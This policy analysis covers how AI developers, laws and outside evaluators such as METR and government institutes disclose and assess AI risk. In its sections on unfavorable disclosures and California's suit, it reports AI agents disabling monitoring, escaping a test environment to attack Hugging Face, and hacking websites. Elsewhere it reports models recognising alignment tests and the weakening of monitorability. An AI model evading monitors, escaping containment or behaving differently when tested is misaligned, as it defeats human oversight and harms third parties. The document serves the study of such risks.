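OpenAI publishes a "system card" with each major model, and Google publishes model cards and safety reports. These mostly describe test results, whether a model has reached a capability level the company considers dangerous, and which safeguards apply, so they are closer to a levee certification than to an estimate of residual risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts gave the grades.

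| Developer | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− |
| xAI | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, which may give it a reason to grade harshly, but that doesn't explain the differences between companies' grades. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers, so the company that writes most openly about its risk hasn't necessarily measured it best.

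xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has published a safety framework. The reviewers found no data on its models' ability to do AI research, and no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. It also didn't return the institute's survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. DeepSeek had published no framework at all.

Even the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold, measures how close its models are to it and can move it later has a lot of room to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

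### What candor costs and earns

An unfavorable report can delay a release while rivals go ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors added safety testing could affect its competitive position. Governments may also act, as in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Nothing shows that Anthropic's disclosures prompted the order, but a rival might still conclude it is safer to publish less.

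Plaintiffs can also use developers' frank statements against them in a lawsuit. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The groups argue that the companies understood the danger and went ahead.

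Developers can also benefit from being candid. Thezvi had been skeptical of risk reports but thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August one, because the company disclosed much more than it had to. Developers that publish early can also influence regulation. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which required other large developers to publish documents similar to those Anthropic already produced.

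A company has reason to stress its risks to investors, because shareholders can sue if it leaves out a serious one. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335 pages of Anthropic's October filing. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public. The length of such lists may reflect lawyers' caution as much as a company's candor.

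In that filing, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Ten weeks earlier, in its August ratings, it had told the public that the risk was "low". The statements are compatible because the ratings covered models that existed by mid-July, while the filing covered what might happen later and gave no estimate of how likely it was. But someone who read only the filing would get a very different impression of the risk from someone who read only the ratings.

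### Unfavorable disclosures and employees' doubts

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two unfavorable disclosures by OpenAI. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

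In its August report, Anthropic disclosed problems in training. According to Thezvi, the company had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure and trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. A model whose reasoning affects its grade may learn to leave out whatever lowers that grade, which would make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehavior.

These disclosures suggest that the companies don't hide everything unfavorable. OpenAI's October finding is especially damaging to the company because it casts doubt on monitoring it relies on. But outsiders can't tell whether these were the worst results or only the worst that the companies were willing to share. Companies also can't disclose problems they haven't noticed. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites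 in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

Some of OpenAI's staff have been much more pessimistic. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which opened the state's suit against OpenAI, quotes current and former employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state chose these statements to support its case, and they neither measure the risk nor prove that OpenAI hid anything. But these employees have seen evidence that the public hasn't, and the state alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market.

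The companies publish some damaging findings, often in useful detail, but they choose which ones and when, and the evidence suggests that they disclose late.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the broadest reporting rules in the United States. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of the risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

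New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act already sets binding duties for developers of the most capable models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the developer must publish | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
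| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the code, a developer gives its full report to the EU's AI Office, so regulators see much more than the public does. The developer must bring in independent evaluators unless it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The EU can fine a company for giving the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, but not for every misleading public statement.

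For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million for a single violation in California.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. That exemption would probably protect an honest mistake like Anthropic's February rating. It also makes a label like "low" very hard to challenge, because a prosecutor would have to show that it was an unreasonable description of a quantity nobody has measured. A specific claim, such as that a filter covers all users, is easier to disprove, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague.

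Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers without clearly triggering the duty to report.

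### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published a report on August 26. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states that pressed the company for more information.

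California sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments. It says the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

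California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but the state says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all of them, so outsiders can't tell.

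OpenAI disputes this account. Boone quotes its spokesperson, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Under its unfair competition law, California can generally show that a business practice was fraudulent by proving that it was likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. The law could therefore reach a sincere but misleading assurance that SB 53 might excuse. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses the company of concealing risks and suppressing internal warnings.

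California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the total would be at least $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each user who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it operates, which could cost far more than the smaller penalty.

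The suit also uses OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. Boone reports that the attorney general cited both the October finding about disabled monitoring and the later research on supervision. If a court relies mainly on those admissions, other developers will have a reason to publish fewer of them. But if it focuses on the specific assurances and the missing incidents, developers will be safer making accurate claims and publishing a complete count.

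## Outside evaluators working with AI companies

AI developers decide which of their findings to publish, so readers of their reports can't tell how much is missing. An outside evaluator can help if the developer gives it access. How much readers gain depends on what the evaluator does with that access and how much of its evidence it is allowed to publish.

### Producing facts and analyzing them

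People use "third-party risk assessment" for several different activities. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, distinguishes producing facts from analyzing evidence. An evaluator produces a fact when it tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. It analyzes evidence when it checks whether the evidence in a company's risk report, most of which the company produced, supports the rating.

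METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercises took place at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and the outsiders found new weaknesses in both. METR has also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. These reviews are mostly analysis.

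Shlegeris doubts that one organization should do both jobs, because they take different skills. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts when the risk is greatest. If he is right, even a rigorous analyst will depend on what the company supplies and will miss faults the company hasn't noticed, such as the classifiers that were off for Anthropic's contractors.

### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

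An evaluator may study private evidence and publish a conclusion that depends on facts the evaluator leaves out. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. For example, an evaluator might write that private facts make the risk look acceptable. Publishing a private test score doesn't count, even though readers have to take the evaluator's word for it.

Evaluators can also have secrets. They often keep their test questions private because a developer could train a model on them. Shlegeris classifies existing work along these lines.

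| Work | Main job | Withholds company secrets | Withholds evaluator's secrets | Comparing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Producing facts | No | Yes | Easy |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Analyzing evidence | Yes | No | Hard |
| METR's 2026 report on four companies | Both | Slightly | No | Very hard, on purpose |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Analyzing evidence | No | No | Easy |

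Comparing companies puts pressure on the weaker ones. It also makes it riskier for a company to share private information, so an evaluator that needs this information may choose to make its results hard to rank.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving a personal view. She considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise for anyone to verify, and wants outside investigators to work like scientists and publish enough for readers to form their own view. Readers could then tell demanding evaluators from friendly ones, and other companies could copy safety measures that work. Scientists outside the industry, who share the danger but little of the profit, could help set standards.

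The cheap-talk model supports Cotra on this last point. If an evaluator publishes only the word "low", readers can't check the claim any more than they could check a builder's. If the evaluator's bias is 0.01 and the builder's is 0.05, the model allows the evaluator seven distinct labels and the builder three. Readers learn more from the less biased speaker, but they have to guess how biased it is, and they still get only a range.

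### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without redactions, and shared additional private evidence in writing and in conversation. METR judged the redactions justified on balance and found that the public version marked them accurately. Both organizations revised their documents during the process, so readers mostly saw the outcome of their discussion.

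In 2026 METR began publishing reviews of more than one version of the same report. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions.

METR did the same in May with the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. A company deserves credit for fixing an error, but the text it wrote before outsiders corrected it is better evidence of how careful the company is.

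Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the results showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. A small sample alone can leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could do a researcher's job, the share of all employees who think so could still be as high as one in seven, at the 95 percent confidence level.

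Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer changes little, but the mistake favored the company's conclusion, and someone who read only the summary could not have found it.

METR also raised the broader objection that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work itself, which could also be dangerous. METR spent much of the following autumn measuring a speedup of this kind.

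On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of what METR found.

A company can also withhold a lot from a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask for comment on specific redactions in the February text. But Anthropic had relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and the survey, and published only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

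### One report on four companies

In May 2026 METR also published a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine private evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

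METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no control over METR's text. METR stated that, except where the public report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The redaction statement could not fully reassure readers, because a company could leave the project without METR announcing it, and METR acknowledged that it had held back some unflattering claims. If six companies had joined such a project and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and might have taken their results as typical. They would have faced the problem Dye described, because they couldn't have told a company that left from one that METR had never examined.

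The option to leave quietly may have helped persuade companies to join the first round. For later rounds, METR could announce the participants before testing starts, so that the public could see if one withdrew.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the acceleration came from AI. Faster progress leaves a company less time to find and fix problems in each model.

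Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The access included test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to use those models itself, so in Shlegeris's terms it was mostly analyzing facts that Anthropic had produced.

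Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the model succeeded. Much of the published support comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
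|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of the tests, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that rivals might tune their models more closely to the tests.

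METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This split is rough because the causes can reinforce one another, but it shows that a company can double its pace without AI alone having doubled it.

Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless.

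Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists in a table the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that the public figures are only part of the reason for METR's conclusion, and probably not the main part.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was implying that the redacted case was stronger than the public one. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. His inference is reasonable but weak, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

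Assuming the worst about anything missing doesn't work well here either. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason would apply whether the evidence pointed to a speedup of 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

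This defense is more convincing for research speed than it would be for most safety questions, because an account of why a company is moving quickly partly shows its rivals how to do the same. A list of times when the company's monitoring failed would help rivals much less, though attackers might want it. But the company with the commercial interest made the cuts, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

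METR had been able to show more in August, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra wrote that a careful reader could interpret that evidence about as well as she could.

Anthropic's interest in the November result is hard to identify. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress may please investors even if it worries regulators. The finding also supported the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the industry to slow down. A company therefore doesn't necessarily want to hide a safety evaluator's findings, even when they are alarming.

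### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public August report put the speedup from AI at less than double ("not yet by a factor of 2"). Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

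METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and the company had a reason to lean toward the lower side. But it understated the speedup by leaving readers with a lower estimate than the evidence supported. Someone told only that the speedup was significant but less than double might have guessed 1.5. An indicator of 1.97 implies an increase over normal speed almost twice as large as that. Publishing the central estimate would have revealed little to a rival.

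Even a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 matters when a company has tied its precautions to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading METR's assessment of October's progress alongside Anthropic's policy. She concluded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

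The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy since February. Outside measurement becomes more important after such an update, even if the update is an improvement.

The public learned of METR's doubt on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the ratings covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it previously would have made in more than seven months. A thorough review can therefore be out of date for the newest models on the day it is published. METR could reduce this problem by publishing a short interim finding whenever it thinks a company may have crossed a threshold, and the full argument later.

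### Who controls the text

Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators on October 15, 2026. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so the company wants evaluators to see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. To count as independent under Anthropic's test, evaluators must, among other things, hold no shares in the company they examine.

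Anthropic gave six people from METR nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk. It can require redactions only in limited categories, and METR is free to criticize the redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

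OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI said that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Four assessors can cover more ground than one, and they may disagree in useful ways where their scopes overlap. If each studies a different question, readers still get only one outside opinion on each.

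METR had worked under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review of the August report or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to only minor changes, none of them to the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers worked entirely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had also included a review of the same risk assessment by its own model, Claude, which is hard to consider independent.

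| | METR's misalignment review, October 20 | METR's research-speed assessment, November 5 | Anthropic's terms announced in October | OpenAI's terms announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Internal risk report | Internal data and interviews | Close to the risk team's access | Within an agreed scope |
| Company's power over publication | Veto | METR mentions no veto | No veto | Can request a delay |
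| What the company can redact | Anything | Any non-public information | Limited categories | Confidential information |

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the writers know it is there. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions, which is reassuring about the final check but doesn't show what the writers might have written without the veto.

It is unclear which terms governed the November assessment. METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and it describes a broader right to redact than the one Anthropic announced. Most likely, METR finished the project under terms it had agreed earlier. The November terms were still better than those for the October review, because METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

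The new terms might not have changed the result much. Anthropic gives computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive material. An assessment of research speed depends on that kind of information, so even a limited category could cover most of the report. Evaluators could make the effect of such terms easier to judge by publishing the relevant parts of their contract with every report.

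### How independent METR is

The critic SE Gyges argues that METR has close social ties to the companies it evaluates, too few staff to examine them properly, and access that the companies can withdraw. Better contract terms would solve only some of these problems.

Outside evaluators and AI developers have social ties. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to that center. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. These ties don't show that anyone softened a finding, but evaluators and developers who know each other and read the same arguments may share assumptions that neither thinks to question. Those assumptions could lead them to overstate a risk as easily as to understate it, since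 many people in this community expect rapid and dangerous progress.

METR's small size limits what it can check. Six months of one person's work and fifteen interviews can test the main points of an argument, but they can't reveal everything that happens inside a large company. Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than money. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies want to hire them too.

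The hardest objection to answer is that outside evaluators depend on companies for access. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models or groups of models, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR can also test a closed model as an ordinary customer after its release. But it needs the company's consent to examine unreleased models or internal records, where the earliest signs of danger are likely to appear.

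A reader of Shlegeris's post compared this position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. The reader believed that Andersen had kept quiet to avoid losing a very large client. Shlegeris agreed that this tension was concerning, but said Redwood was mostly free of it because losing official relationships with AI developers would be unpleasant but would not threaten Redwood's survival.

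METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies give it access and don't charge it for using their models. Not being paid gives it an advantage over Andersen and over the engineers whom levee districts hire. But an evaluator can need access as much as a firm needs fees. If METR lost its access to Anthropic, it would keep its donations but could no longer do the work that donors value most.

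The best evidence in METR's favor is that criticizing Anthropic has not yet ended their relationship. In May, METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company had miscounted a survey. In August, Anthropic let METR begin a much deeper investigation. METR then published its doubt about the early-warning threshold while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

However, METR accepted the company's overall rating in its reviews of the 2025 pilot and of both 2026 sections on automated research. The public has not yet seen how a developer would respond if METR disagreed with the rating and called the risk high. A company that tolerates criticism of its arguments may still withdraw access from an evaluator whose verdict could stop a release. Contracts that guarantee access for a fixed period would help, as would a rule that either side must publicly explain an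 early end to the work. Changes to how evaluators are paid and chosen, such as pooled funding or random assignment, could further reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies.

Deep access also creates a security risk for companies. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company's secrets could be stolen from any evaluator that holds them, so a developer has a legitimate reason to limit how many evaluators get deep access and to demand good security from them.

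### Judging companies on public information

Some evaluators avoid these problems by working without confidential information. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on published material and the companies' answers to a survey. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI have also rated developers from the outside. No company can end such a project by withdrawing access, and readers can check the evidence themselves.

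These evaluators have to decide how to rate a company that discloses nothing, which Shlegeris describes as a dilemma. Suppose outsiders' best guess for a typical company's security is 5 out of 10. If the evaluator gives silent companies that score, a company that knows it deserves a 3 gains two points by staying silent. If the evaluator gives them a zero instead, the weak company does better to publish. But a company that deserves an 8 and has good reasons for secrecy also gets a zero, and people who know its real practices stop trusting the ratings.

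AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about its security practices. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or usable. Employees are an important audience for such ratings because they can press for changes from inside, and they are also best placed to notice when a low score is wrong.

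Separate grades for safety and disclosure would help. A company that discloses nothing would get a low grade for disclosure, which outsiders can observe, and a best guess with a wide range for its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute already grades information sharing separately from risk assessment, but its F for DeepSeek's risk assessment is still hard to interpret because an outsider can't easily tell whether the company does no serious assessment or does some and keeps it private.

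An embedded evaluator could fill some of these gaps without revealing much. For example, it might confirm that a company tests a particular safeguard every week and that an outsider has seen the results. The makers of an index would have to trust the evaluator to report a specific fact honestly, which requires less trust than accepting its private judgment that the company is safe.

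## Government safety institutes

METR needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model. A government could require access by law, but so far only the European Union has given its main AI body anything close to that power. The UK and US bodies rely on agreements with companies.

### What each body can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organization inside the government's science department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself "not a regulator" and took no responsibility for companies' decisions to release a model. It can test unreleased models only if the developer agrees. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, questioned this arrangement in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

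An MP later asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. In a Commons transcript, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Neither would give the institute access to a developer's unreleased model. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September 2026 called for putting the institute on a statutory footing.

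The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan.

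The Commerce Department itself has stronger tools. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive to Anthropic that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, until the government reversed it, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They object that officials used discretion instead of a process set out in law, both to issue the order and to reverse it. From such an order, the public can learn that officials think a model is dangerous, but not how dangerous.

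The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, order access to its model and source code for testing, and fine it for refusing. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or take the model off the market. These powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so they might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

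| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
| How does it get access to models? | By agreement | By agreement | By order, if necessary |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No, but its parent department has suspended two models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| What does it publish? | Selected test results and trends | Selected test results and benchmarks | Mostly guidance and rules |
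| Does it publish an overall risk for a named model? | No | No | No |

### Test results without a total

The UK's AI Security Institute does not publish a total for residual risk. It wrote in 2024 that its tests were not comprehensive assessments and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science is too new for an outside evaluation to serve as a certificate.

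Much of what the AI Security Institute publishes describes groups of models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute had published its expectations in May, so readers could compare them with the results.

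The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence, but the 96 percent figure does not measure the probability of harm.

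The institute's monitoring research mainly helps estimate one term in Anthropic's risk formula, the share of the harm that the mitigations miss. If that share rises from 10 percent to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the risk doubles, so the trend is useful even without an estimate of total risk. Calculating the total still requires estimates of the other terms, and the public ones usually come from the developer.

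CAISI has also published results for named models. In September 2025 it reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test covers one safeguard and doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model or what damage they could do.

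The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies because of its capabilities, which the law presumes it has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The label therefore describes the danger before safeguards, even though it sounds like an overall verdict. A developer could greatly strengthen its protections and its model would still be on the list.

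Declining to give a total for residual risk is more honest than inventing one, but it leaves others to supply the overall impression. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release on the first trends report, announced "huge strides" in safeguards but acknowledged in the same sentence that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, had risen about fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

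Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 600 would persist for ten minutes but only 20 for seven hours. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours instead of ten minutes, the number who succeed falls from 600 to 20. That is progress, but those 20 are probably the most determined, and any of them could share the method with the rest.

### What a government speaker can offer

The best argument for having a government institute state residual risk is that it can know things no developer or charity can. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run some national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* agrees that government institutes have security information the companies lack. The size of the risk depends partly on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, which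 its developer may know. It also depends on how many groups want a weapon and what they are missing, which intelligence agencies are more likely to know.

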